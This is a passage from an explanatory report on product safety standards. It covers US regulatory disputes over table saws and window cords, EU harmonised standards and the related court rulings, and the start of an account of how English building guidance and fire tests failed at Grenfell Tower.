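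The same study also estimated that the risk of injury was about seven times higher on saws with traditional guards. The Power Tool Institute, which represents most of the large manufacturers, thought this proved that the voluntary standard was working. The national figures make an effect of that size hard to believe. If half the saws in use had been replaced by a type with a seventh of the risk, and people used them as before, injuries should have fallen by more than 40%. The Commission's yearly estimates are uncertain by about 20% in either direction, so a small improvement might not show up in them, but one that large probably would.

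CPSC's continuous series of hospital estimates shows no discernible change in injuries from 2004 to 2018. In 2011 the Commission put medically treated injuries at about 67,300 a year in 2007 and 2008, compared with about 49,200 in 2017, but these totals came from separate special studies and can give a misleading impression of progress.

The proposal's weakest point was competition. It was a performance standard that any technology could in principle meet, but in January 2017, four months before the Commission first proposed it, the US International Trade Commission had barred imports of Bosch's saw for infringing two SawStop patents. By 2023 patents covering the technology had begun to expire, and a European maker, Felder, had invented a different system, but sold it only on a saw that could cost more than $25,000. The Commission hoped that a three-year wait before the rule took effect would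 give other manufacturers time to develop alternatives or negotiate licences.

The rule would also more than double the price of the cheapest saws, to $400 or more, and total sales could fall by 17% to 50%. The Commission still estimated net benefits of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, because it valued the harm from blade injuries at nearly $4 billion, 69% of it for pain and suffering. Most people who commented on the 2017 proposal opposed it, often because they wanted to decide for themselves whether the protection was worth the money. The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses, wrote in *Comment Letter CPSC Table Saws* (2024) that the rule would drive most, if not all, small manufacturers of table saws out of the market.

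The Commission never issued a final rule. On 20 August 2025, under acting chairman Peter Feldman, it announced that it would drop the proposal along with several others. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objected in general terms to rules that raised costs, restricted choice or reduced competition. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws, off-road vehicles* reported that consumer advocates called the decision "politics and cruelty" and predicted more amputations. According to the Federal Register (2025), the formal withdrawal took effect on 29 September 2025, and any future attempt will need a new proposal. Buyers can still choose a saw with a blade-stopping system, but the voluntary standard requires only the guard and the riving knife.

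The Commission had preliminarily found the voluntary standard inadequate in 2023, and it did not reverse that finding when it withdrew the rule. The Act did not require it to, because the deference test only restricts when the Commission may regulate, and an inadequate standard does not by itself oblige it to issue a rule. The Commission can also drop a proposal if it decides that a rule would not be in the public interest.

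### Window cords: eight standards and a vacated rule

A child can strangle on a window blind cord that is within reach of a bed or sofa. In 1996 the Window Covering Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, adopted a voluntary standard that limited cord length, required warnings and eliminated cords that ended in a loop. It has since revised the standard seven times. The 2018 edition required stock products, the ready-made blinds sold in shops, to be cordless or have only short or inaccessible cords. Custom products, made to order, could keep longer cords. They accounted for 44% of units sold and a larger share of revenue.

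The Commission counted at least 209 fatal and near-fatal strangulations of children aged eight or under between January 2009 and December 2021. In 123 of these cases, it could not tell whether the blind was stock or custom.

In January 2022 the Commission proposed to apply the stock requirements to custom products as well. The trade association presented a tougher draft of its own standard the same month and approved it in August, before the Commission had finished. The Commission considered the new standard inadequate and unanimously issued its rule on 28 November, giving manufacturers 180 days to comply. Custom blinds would have to be cordless or have cords that were either inaccessible or no longer than eight inches. In explaining the rule, CPSC (2022) pointed out that Canada had already eliminated hazardous cords on all window coverings and that manufacturers there had found affordable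 substitutes.

The association sued, and in September 2023 a three-judge panel of a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., struck down the rule. But the association lost on the deference test, because the court agreed that the Commission had good evidence that the voluntary standard was inadequate (Pan, 2023, *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission*). The 2018 edition made a rigid wand the default on custom blinds, but customers could order a cord instead. Both the 2018 and 2022 editions allowed continuous loops if a device fixed to the wall held them taut, but customers could leave the device off, and some children had become entangled even when it was installed. The 2022 edition also let a retractable cord extend by 36 inches.

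Pan accepted that the Commission could aim to eliminate the danger, even if the industry's standard had reduced it. This is a generous reading of the Commission's power, since almost any standard that leaves some risk could then count as inadequate. The rule failed for other reasons:

- The Commission had not published the incident reports behind its estimate of benefits, so the manufacturers could not check them. It could have removed the families' private details first.
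- It had calculated the cost of changing custom blinds from the prices of stock ones, which are cheaper on average.
- It had insisted on the 180-day deadline because one manufacturer said this was easily long enough. At least 401 commenters from the industry disagreed, and the Commission's own staff had recommended one or two years.

The Commission could have corrected all three faults, but it does not appear to have issued a replacement rule. Three months after the ruling, Feldman (2023) argued in *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman on Proposed Table Saw Rule* that the Commission now also had to disclose its injury data for the table-saw proposal.

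The industry's 2022 standard took effect on 1 June 2024. It bans free-hanging cords on custom blinds, and the Window Covering Safety Council's *Revised ANSI/WCMA Window Covering Safety Standard Goes into Effect* (2024) predicted that the vast majority of custom products sold in the United States would be cordless. This is much safer than the position in 2018, and the Commission's threat probably contributed. But the standard still permits some continuous loops with tension devices, one of the features the Commission had objected to, and older blinds will stay in people's homes for years.

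Stock blinds face stricter regulation because a separate 2022 rule classified the cords that the 2018 standard prohibits on them as a "substantial product hazard". That classification allows the Commission to seek recalls and helps officials stop dangerous imports. The lawsuit did not concern that rule. The Commission can also win in court when it prepares its evidence well. Justia's *Magnetsafety.org v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2025) describes another appeals court's decision to uphold a rule on small magnets, which can injure children who swallow them. The challengers argued that voluntary standards were enough, but the court accepted that the Commission had fixed the problems that caused an earlier version to fail.

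### Toys and infant products after 2008

In the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008, Congress ended the Commission's duty to defer to voluntary standards for many children's products. The Commission had to review the voluntary standards for durable infant and toddler products, such as cribs, high chairs and baby walkers, and issue mandatory ones. Each mandatory standard had to be substantially the same as the voluntary one, or stricter if that would further reduce the risk of injury. From 2009 the Commission had to issue standards for at least two types of product every six months until it had covered them all. Congress also made ASTM's existing toy standard mandatory.

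The Commission could make these rules through ordinary public notice and comment, without first finding the voluntary standard inadequate. It adopts a good voluntary standard for baby walkers as law, but has to leave a good standard for custom blinds voluntary.

Congress also provided a way to keep the law up to date, which OSHA's dated references did not allow. When a standards body revises a standard that the Commission has adopted for an infant product, the new version normally becomes law 180 days after the body notifies the Commission. The Commission can prevent this if it decides within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. This combines the speed of an undated reference with a government veto, but the Commission must notice a bad revision before the 90 days end.

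Manufacturers of children's products must have an approved laboratory test them before sale, whereas makers of most other regulated products can certify their own. The Commission can also act against a product for breaking the mandatory standard. For example, CPSC's *ABC Trading Recalls Light-Up Children's Toys* (2026) announced a recall of toys that violated the toy standard and exposed children to batteries they could swallow.

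The Commission has used its power over infant products where no voluntary standard existed. Katsas's 2022 appeals court opinion in *Finnbin, LLC v. CPSC* upheld a mandatory standard for all previously unregulated infant sleep products. Congress went further that year and banned padded crib bumpers and sleepers that hold a baby at an angle of more than ten degrees, regardless of how well they were made.

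### Cheit's four comparisons

The table-saw and window-cord disputes seem to confirm the common view that governments make standards too strict and industry makes them too lax. In *Setting Safety Standards*, the political scientist Ross Cheit (1990) tested that view on older cases by comparing public and private standards for the same hazard.

One pair of standards covered explosions in grain elevators, tall storage buildings where a spark can ignite airborne dust. OSHA wrote one and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private body, wrote the other. OSHA's was stricter. Its 1987 rule required operators to act when dust in the most dangerous areas was more than an eighth of an inch deep, a limit that the grain industry fought in court.

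For woodstoves, however, the private standard protected buyers more than the federal one. The Commission required manufacturers to supply labels and instructions, including how far to keep a stove from the wall. UL tested the stoves to see whether they made nearby surfaces dangerously hot.

Cheit compared the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with the NFPA on aircraft fire safety. The FAA could compel airlines to install equipment, and in 1985 it required them to carry extinguishers containing halon, a gas particularly effective against cabin fires. The NFPA's standard for aircraft extinguishers was not binding unless someone adopted it.

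The last pair covered gas space heaters without a flue, which can use up the oxygen in a closed room and produce carbon monoxide. In 1980 the Commission required a sensor that would shut off the gas when oxygen ran low. It revoked the rule in 1984, after the gas industry had added the same protection to its private standard. Deference worked here much as Congress had intended, although the federal rule came first.

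Across the four pairs, Cheit found that some private standards were surprisingly strict, and that private bodies often took more care over fair procedure than their critics assumed. Government was better placed to pay for research and to collect evidence of what happened in homes and workplaces. An engineer on a private committee may not know how many people a heater has killed, even if he or she knows exactly how it works.

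Cheit also explained why private standards need not be weak. Many manufacturers cannot walk away from a supposedly voluntary standard, although the usual theory assumes that they can and that committees water down their standards as a result. Cities wrote UL standards into their building codes, gas companies generally refused to connect appliances without the American Gas Association's certificate, and large retailers such as J. C. Penney put private standards in their purchase orders. Many private standards bodies were also independent or professional organisations, not trade associations.

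Cheit's four pairs are too few to show how often private standards are strict, and the table-saw case shows a limit to his argument. UL is an independent body whose own research supported blade-contact protection, but it could not get the requirement through its committee. Ordinary saws sold well without the device, so their makers faced none of the outside pressure that Cheit described in the market for gas appliances. His evidence supports looking at who can make companies comply and who collects the injury data, rather than assuming that a standard is weak because a private body wrote it.

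### Voluntary standards in American courts

A person hurt by a product can sue the manufacturer whether or not the Commission has made a rule. In a negligence case, most courts let the manufacturer introduce a voluntary standard as evidence of due care, because it shows what experts thought was sensible and practical at the time. The injured person can use a breach of the standard as evidence of carelessness. The jury decides how much weight to give the standard, which may depend on whether it covered the hazard that caused the injury and whether the manufacturer knew about dangers the standard missed.

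*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the classic American case, shows why following a standard is not usually a complete defence. Two tugboats without working radio receivers missed the weather forecasts and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a useful device and that the courts must decide what care requires.

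Table-saw manufacturers faced the same argument. In 2010 a federal jury in Massachusetts awarded $1.5 million to Carlos Osorio, a flooring worker who had badly injured his hand on a Ryobi saw. His lawyers argued that the saw should have had technology like SawStop's, although almost every competing saw lacked it. An appeals court upheld the award the following year in *Osorio v. One World Technologies*. Other juries have sided with manufacturers, so the risk of a lawsuit gave companies a reason to consider the device but did not clearly require them to fit it.

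Under strict product liability, even a careful manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defective product. Compliance with a standard can help show that a design was reasonable, but some courts consider this evidence a distraction because it shifts attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld a trial judge's decision to bar a scaffold manufacturer from telling the jury that its product met industry and government standards.

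Even compliance with a mandatory CPSC standard does not remove liability under state law, and Congress repeated this when it made the garage-door standard compulsory. State legislatures can give standards more weight. Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design that met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the relevant risk, but the injured person can rebut this by proving that the standard was inadequate. Some states have since created defences for AI developers who follow recognised frameworks.

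## European product law: standards that create a presumption of compliance

In the United States, a good enough voluntary standard can stop the Consumer Product Safety Commission from making a rule. In the European Union, legislators first impose a broad duty, such as making toys safe, and private standards bodies then work out what it means for particular products. If a manufacturer follows the resulting harmonised standard, the authorities in every member state must presume that its product complies. The European Commission (2025) counts more than 3,600 harmonised standards.

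### Why Europe gave up writing detailed rules

The European Economic Community wanted goods to move freely between its members, but each country had its own safety rules, and a heater that was legal in France might need a redesign for Germany. The Community first tried to replace the national rules with detailed European ones. Every government had to agree to each directive, so any government could delay it over a dimension or a test method. Some directives took more than a decade, and by then the technology had often changed.

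There were two precedents for a different approach. A 1973 directive on electrical equipment set general safety objectives and relied on standards for the details. In the 1979 *Cassis de Dijon* case, the Court of Justice ruled that Germany could not keep out a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol. Goods that one member state allowed on sale could generally be sold in the others, unless a restriction served an important public interest such as health. The Community therefore needed common rules only where such an interest was at stake.

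On 7 May 1985 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted the "New Approach". European laws would state only essential requirements, standards bodies would supply the technical detail, and the standards would stay voluntary. From 1987 a treaty change let the Council pass most of these laws by a qualified majority. The first New Approach directive, adopted that year, covered simple pressure vessels such as compressed-air tanks, which pose a hazard similar to the one ASME's boiler committee had dealt with. A directive on toys followed in 1988.

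*The harmonized standards before the ECJ*, a commentary on European case law, calls the New Approach an effective way of removing technical barriers to trade. That was its main purpose, but removing trade barriers is not evidence that products became safer. In 2008 the EU added the New Legislative Framework, a common set of definitions, checking procedures and duties that later product laws could copy, as the AI Act did.

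### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Suppose the EU wants a European version of H 100, the imaginary helmet standard. Bicycle helmets fall under a 2016 regulation on personal protective equipment. One of its essential requirements is that such equipment absorb enough shock to prevent injury, up to the point where it would become too bulky or heavy to wear. The regulation does not specify a drop height or a maximum deceleration.

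The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a request describing what the standard must cover and when it is due. After a committee of member states votes on the request, the Commission sends it to CEN, CENELEC or ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. Only these three, all private bodies, can write harmonised standards. They have a month to accept or refuse the request.

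If CEN accepts, a technical committee drafts the standard much as an ISO committee would, and it can adopt an ISO text outright. The EU subsidises organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental groups and small businesses in this work, but they cannot vote on the result. National standards bodies collect public comments during an enquiry and then vote, and larger countries' votes count for more. Once a standard passes, every CEN member, including any that voted against it, must publish it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting national standard.

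An annex, usually called Annex ZA, matches clauses of the standard to the essential requirements they cover. For H 100, it would pair the drop test with the requirement on shock absorption. The regulation also requires materials that do not harm the wearer's health. If H 100 has no clause on chemicals in the chin strap, the annex leaves that requirement out, and a manufacturer has to show compliance with it separately.

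The Commission then assesses whether the standard meets the request, with help from outside consultants. If it does, the Commission cites the standard's number, date and title, but not its text, in the *Official Journal of the European Union*, where the EU publishes its laws. Citation creates the presumption of conformity, but only for the edition cited and the requirements it covers. When the Commission cites a new edition, it often lets manufacturers use the old one for a transitional period.

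If a member state or the European Parliament objects to a standard, the Commission can refuse to cite it, or can withdraw or restrict the citation. In January 2015, for example, the Commission cited a standard for diggers and other earth-moving machines but excluded the clause on the driver's field of view, after an objection that the clause did not protect people near the machine.

### CE marking and what happens after sale

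Before selling a bicycle helmet, the manufacturer assesses its risks, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product meets EU law and attaches the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement, though shoppers often mistake it for official approval. The law that covers a product determines whether anyone else must check it. A bicycle helmet needs a type examination by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, even if the manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard. The makers of many toys and electrical goods can do all the checking themselves.

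National market surveillance authorities inspect products after they reach the market. They can order a manufacturer to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous product even if it meets a harmonised standard, although the presumption of compliance then puts the burden of proof on the authorities. If the standard is at fault, the case can lead the Commission to restrict or withdraw its citation.

Enforcement is probably the weakest part of the system. Authorities can examine only a small share of products, and a seller outside the EU can print a CE mark on anything. Toy Industries of Europe, a manufacturers' association, bought more than 100 toys from third-party sellers on online marketplaces and reported in 2024 that 80% failed EU safety standards. Its members compete with those sellers, so it had an interest in finding unsafe toys. Still, the result suggests that better standards would do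 little for buyers when manufacturers ignore the standards.

### What a manufacturer must do if it ignores the standard

A manufacturer that rejects H 100 has to choose its own test, justify the pass mark and explain in its technical file why the helmet protects the wearer well enough. The notified body will probably compare the result with H 100 anyway, because the standard is the best available guide to what experts consider safe.

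For toys, the law itself makes it more expensive to depart from standards. Under the 2009 toy directive, a manufacturer can assess its own toy if it applies harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. If it departs from them, or no suitable standard exists, it must pay a notified body to examine a sample.

Customers can add to the pressure to follow a standard. *Fra.bo* (2012) concerned an Italian manufacturer of copper pipe fittings that lost its certificate from DVGW, a German body. German law presumed that certified fittings were acceptable, and hardly any German customer would buy uncertified ones. The Court of Justice held that the EU's rules on free movement of goods applied to DVGW, although it was a private association, because it effectively controlled access to the market. The standard was national, not harmonised, but harmonised standards can create the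 same commercial pressure.

Harmonised standards also restrict governments, even though they are voluntary for manufacturers. Germany required extra national approval for certain construction products that already carried the CE mark, because it thought the European standards left gaps. In 2014 the Court ruled that this was illegal. A state that considers a harmonised standard too weak has to use the objection procedure, and it must normally let the products in until its objection succeeds.

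### James Elliott: a private standard becomes part of EU law

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, arose from a dispute over a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. James Elliott Construction laid the floors on 225 millimetres of crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. Cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable, and the builder spent €1.5 million on repairs. It blamed pyrite, a sulphur-containing mineral that can swell inside the rock, and sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract.

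Tests on rock taken from the building showed that it did not meet the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur. Ireland's High Court found for the builder. On appeal, the Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, given that a private body had written it.

The Court of Justice said that it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal "forms part of EU law". Manufacturers could prove compliance by other means, but the standard still had legal effects because it determined which products were presumed to comply and could circulate freely. The judges also stressed the Commission's control, since it had commissioned the standard, approved the work programme, received progress reports and checked the final draft before citing it.

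None of this helped Irish Asphalt, because the Court held that the standard governed access to the market and did not bind an Irish court in a contract dispute on how or when to test the rock. The presumption of conformity also did not oblige the Irish court to find that the rock was of merchantable quality. A buyer can therefore win a contract claim over a product that regulators would have to presume fit for sale.

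Lawyers disagree about how broadly to read the phrase "part of EU law". The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* argues that it concerns only the Court's power to interpret standards when national courts refer questions to it. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, expected the ruling to allow European judges to become more involved in technical standardisation. The July after the ruling, the European Parliament called for more control and accountability, as Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017) describe in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*.

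The Court had justified treating standards bodies' work as law partly by pointing to the Commission's supervision, which gave the Commission a reason to supervise more closely. In the years after the ruling, the Commission checked drafts more formally, and standards bodies complained of a growing backlog of finished standards awaiting citation. Treating standards as law also made it harder to explain why citizens had to buy them.

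### Cigarettes: the law requires a disputed test

The EU's 2014 tobacco directive limits each cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide, and requires laboratories to measure these with ISO methods. The directive incorporates these methods by reference and allows no alternative, unlike the rules for helmets and toys, where following a standard creates a presumption of compliance.

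In the ISO test, a machine draws smoke through the cigarette. Many filters have tiny holes that let in fresh air and dilute the smoke. The machine leaves these holes open, but a smoker's lips and fingers cover some of them. *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?*, from the Dutch campaign website TabakNee, puts real emissions at two to three times the official figures on average. The industry also had a large part in designing the test. Stella Bialous and Derek Yach studied internal tobacco company documents for *Whose standard is it, anyway?* (2001) and found that an industry research association had supplied much of the basis for ISO's tobacco standards.

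In 2018 the Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation (Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd) asked the Dutch product safety authority to make sure that cigarettes complied when people actually smoked them. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court in Rotterdam. The Rotterdam court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The foundation argued that people could not be bound by test methods that the EU had never published in the Official Journal and that ISO sold for a fee.

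The Court ruled in February 2022 that the directive was valid and that the ISO methods were compulsory. It held that the methods were enforceable against cigarette manufacturers, who could obtain the official text through their national standards bodies, but that an unpublished standard could not bind the general public. The Rotterdam court then decided that the methods were not enforceable against the foundation, and that they conflicted with the directive because they took too little account of smokers blocking the filter.

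The tobacco companies and the Dutch authorities appealed, and the dispute returned to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 21 April 2026, the court ruled that the foundation could not insist on a different test, because it did have access to the official ISO texts (*Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes*, 2026). The court added that access to such standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory", and that the EU must pay for it, especially where someone owns the intellectual property.

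The outcome was fairly comfortable for standards bodies. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and pointed out that it did not affect copyright. The foundation won free access to a test it considers misleading, but only the EU can replace that test. The directive already allows the Commission to adapt the methods as the science develops.

### Public.Resource.Org: who may read a harmonised standard

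Between the two cigarette rulings, the Court dealt with access to harmonised standards. In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, the American non-profit that ASTM had sued for posting standards online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for four CEN standards. Three covered toys, including chemistry sets, and the fourth covered nickel, which can cause skin allergies. The Commission refused, saying disclosure would harm CEN's commercial interests, and in 2021 the EU's General Court agreed.

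On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned both decisions. EU rules on access to documents allow the Commission to protect commercial interests unless there is an "overriding public interest" in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because harmonised standards are part of EU law, and people may need to read them to find out whether a product or service meets its legal requirements.

The Court did not decide whether copyright protected the standards, although its adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed that it should not. *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024), by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, emphasised that the judges had not followed her proposal. Fortuna (2024), reporting for Euronews, nevertheless saw the ruling as a threat to a lucrative business.

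In practice, access has been less open than the ruling might suggest. National standards bodies set up platforms for consulting the texts, according to IBF Solutions' *New ruling in the case of 'Free access to harmonised standards'*. A reader who applies to the EU must first log in. One applicant complained in July 2024 that the Commission had not replied in time. According to the European Commission (2025), it sent a link to its download page in November and said that it held only the cover and foreword of one of the standards in English.

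ISO and IEC have more at stake than the four original documents. CEN and CENELEC adopt many international standards as European ones, often with the same text, so free access for European readers could reduce sales everywhere else. ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025) records their complaints that the Commission had not consulted them before disclosing their standards, and had not considered whether the public interest in harmonised standards extended to international ones.

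### PIP and Schmitt: what a notified body checks

A standard doesn't protect people when a manufacturer can break it unnoticed. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants. The law required a notified body to approve its quality system, and in 1997 PIP hired the German company TÜV Rheinland for this. From 2001 PIP filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its paperwork. TÜV announced its visits in advance, so PIP's staff had time to hide the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it.

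French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, about 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. An EU scientific committee later confirmed that the implants were more likely to rupture than other brands, though it found no convincing evidence of other serious health effects. A French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

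PIP was insolvent, so many women sued TÜV. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who received her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, claimed €40,000. She argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's highest civil court asked the Court of Justice what the medical devices directive required of a notified body.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, decided on 16 February 2017, the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records. It had to audit the quality system, examine the design file where the law required one and carry out periodic inspections. But if it came across evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court also accepted that the directive was meant to protect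 patients, but held that whether a careless notified body had to compensate them depended on national law.

Schmitt lost in Germany a few months later because the German court found no sign that TÜV had received such a warning. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held that TÜV had been negligent, in a case involving other women. Courts applying national liability law can therefore reach different conclusions about the same inspections.

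The ruling showed that the system depended heavily on honest manufacturers. An audit of a quality system compares a company's procedures with its records, and PIP had falsified its records. The Medical Devices Regulation, adopted less than two months after the judgment, requires notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples. These checks would make PIP's method much riskier, but visits can still be years apart, and the manufacturer still chooses and pays its notified body.

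### Common specifications and the 2026 reforms

When standards bodies deliver late, deliver something inadequate or refuse a request, the essential requirements still apply, but manufacturers lose the easiest way to prove that they have met them. The Commission can respond by adopting a "common specification", a technical document in the form of an EU legal act. Following a common specification also creates a presumption of conformity. *Omnibus packages*, by KAN, a German organisation that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes common specifications as an alternative when the standards bodies have failed to deliver an adequate harmonised standard.

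Some laws, including the one on medical devices, already allow common specifications. In May 2025 the European Commission (2025) proposed adding them to product laws that had no such alternative and setting uniform conditions for adopting them. The Council of the EU's 2026 text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, covers products including machinery, batteries, gas appliances and personal protective equipment. Under the proposal, the Commission could write its own drop test if CEN never finished H 100.

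The Council wanted to limit the Commission's power to adopt common specifications. According to a statement republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, it insisted that they serve only as a fallback when harmonised standards are unavailable or insufficient. Standards bodies worry that an impatient Commission will bypass them. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), warned that copyright could prevent the Commission from reusing existing standards, and that extending the fallback before reforming the wider system risked fragmentation and uncertainty.

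The case for the fallback is that it gives committees a reason to finish, as the American Commission's notices do, and prevents an industry from delaying a standard it dislikes. But the European Commission has fewer engineers than the committees it would replace, so it might have to rely on the same industry experts, with less time for public comment and fewer chances to find mistakes.

The European Commission (2026) told Parliament that it planned to revise the standardisation rules, the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance together as a "European Product Act". It published its proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation on 6 October 2026. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, attributes the revision partly to uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards and partly to the difficulty of keeping up with software. She works for OpenForum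 Europe, which supports open-source software and welcomed the proposal.

EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) lists the main changes:

- The Commission would set clearer deadlines for the standards it requests, and the regulation would clarify when it may use common specifications instead.
- Manufacturers could use interim documents to show conformity while a committee was still working on the full standard.
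- Organisations other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI could contribute to urgent or highly specialised work, and the EU could make more use of outside specifications under certain conditions.
- Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small companies, civil society, academics and public authorities.
- Dedicated online repositories would give free access to standards developed under EU law.

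The Commission estimates that the changes would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, which is still longer than ISO's normal limit. Faster development may also make wider participation harder, because volunteers from small organisations need time to read drafts. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), dated 3 December, welcomed the aims but called for stronger representation of small companies. Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on the proposal, so the 2012 regulation remains in force.

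### The new product liability directive

People injured by a product can also sue, and the EU is about to make that easier. The Community adopted its first product liability directive in July 1985, less than three months after the New Approach. The directive imposed strict liability, but injured people still had to prove that the product was defective and had caused the harm. If the product was complicated, they might have to pay for expert evidence about a design they had never seen.

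Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 Product Liability Directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It expressly covers software. A court must take relevant safety requirements into account when it decides whether a product is defective, and must presume a defect in three situations: the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to produce, the product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, or the injured person shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. The injured person must still prove the damage and, unless the court presumes causation, that the defect caused it.

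The third situation applies only when a mandatory requirement is breached, and a harmonised standard is normally voluntary. Suppose a rider suffers a head injury while wearing a helmet that would have failed H 100. Failing the test does not by itself trigger the presumption, because the manufacturer was free to prove safety in another way. But if the manufacturer had no good alternative evidence, the failed test would help the rider show that the helmet did not meet the essential requirement on shock absorption. Some lawyers may rely on *James Elliott* to argue that breaching the standard is enough, since it is part of EU law, and national courts will have to address that argument.

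Following H 100 does not give a manufacturer immunity either. The directive provides a defence when legal requirements caused the defect, but this will rarely help a manufacturer that could have exceeded the standard.

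## Grenfell Tower: how guidance and fire tests failed in English building control

In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in west London, spread into the outside wall. It reached the roof about half an hour after the first emergency call. The UK Government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response* reports that 72 people died, 18 of them children.

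Contractors had re-clad the tower during a refurbishment between 2012 and 2016. They fixed foam insulation to the old concrete, left a gap for ventilation and covered the gap with panels of aluminium composite material (ACM), a sheet of plastic between two thin sheets of aluminium. The plastic was polyethylene, which melts and burns easily. In experiments described in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, scientists in Edinburgh found that the panels could release far more energy than anything else in the wall. Yet the manufacturers of both the panels and the insulation had test results and certificates to show their customers.

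### A short law and long guidance

England's building regulations used to be detailed, and the 1976 version ran to 306 pages. Michael Heseltine, the minister responsible from 1979, wanted as much self-regulation and as little government interference as possible. The 1985 regulations were only 25 pages long. They set out what a building had to achieve and left the technical detail to official guidance. By the time of the refurbishment, B4(1) required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", given the building's height, use and position.

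| Layer | Who wrote it | Legal force | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement B4(1) | Ministers | Binding, and councils could enforce it | The result, with no test or figure |
| Approved Document B | The government department for building | Guidance that a court could take into account | Two ways to meet B4(1) in a tall building |
| BS 476 and BS 8414 | Committees of the British Standards Institution | None of their own | Methods for testing how materials and walls burn |
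| BR 135 | The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a laboratory | None of its own | Pass criteria for BS 8414 |
| Product certificates | Certifiers such as the British Board of Agrément (BBA) | None | The ratings a product had achieved |

Only B4(1) was hard law, and it was the vaguest layer, {O,-,D} in the shorthand for obligation, precision and delegation. Nobody defined "adequately", so the builder and the building control officer had to decide what it meant for each wall. Lawyers for some of the bereaved and survivors argued in BSR Team 1's *Phase 2 Module 6 Written Opening* that the government had weakened the rule by adding the word in 1992. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, however, the 1985 version required "adequate" resistance, ministers deleted the qualifier in the version that took effect in 1992, and a 1999 amendment restored it.

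The industry looked to Approved Document B instead. Under section 7 of the Building Act 1984, a builder accused of breaking the regulations could cite compliance with the guidance as evidence in its favour, and failure to comply counted against it. This was weaker than the European presumption of conformity, since a court could weigh the guidance against other evidence. But designers, contractors and many building control officers came to treat compliance with the guidance as compliance with the law. The inquiry suspected that a few cynically wanted the legal protection, and that many more felt comfortable with definite instructions. The habit formed easily because the first Approved Documents repeated much of the old regulations.

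The 1992 and 2000 editions of the guidance warned that combustible materials might be dangerous in a tall building even if the wall's surface had the recommended rating. Officials dropped the clause about the surface rating in 2006.

The same edition offered designers two routes, which Lane quotes from the 2013 version in her *Supplemental Phase 1 Report*. They could follow the recommendations for each part of the wall, or show that the whole wall met the BR 135 criteria in a BS 8414 test. On the first route, insulation in a building over 18 metres had to be of "limited combustibility", but the outer surface needed only a Class 0 rating, or Class B in the European system, which runs from A1 (safest) to F.

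### Class 0: an indoor test for an outdoor wall

Officials defined Class 0 in the guidance, not in a British Standard, but a product could qualify by meeting the limits in two tests from the BS 476 series. In one, a laboratory heats the face of a sample 225 millimetres square for 20 minutes and compares the temperature of the gases with that of gases from an inert board. In the other, it places a longer sample at right angles to a hot panel and measures how far flames travel along the sample. Class 0 allowed them to travel up to 165 millimetres in ten minutes.

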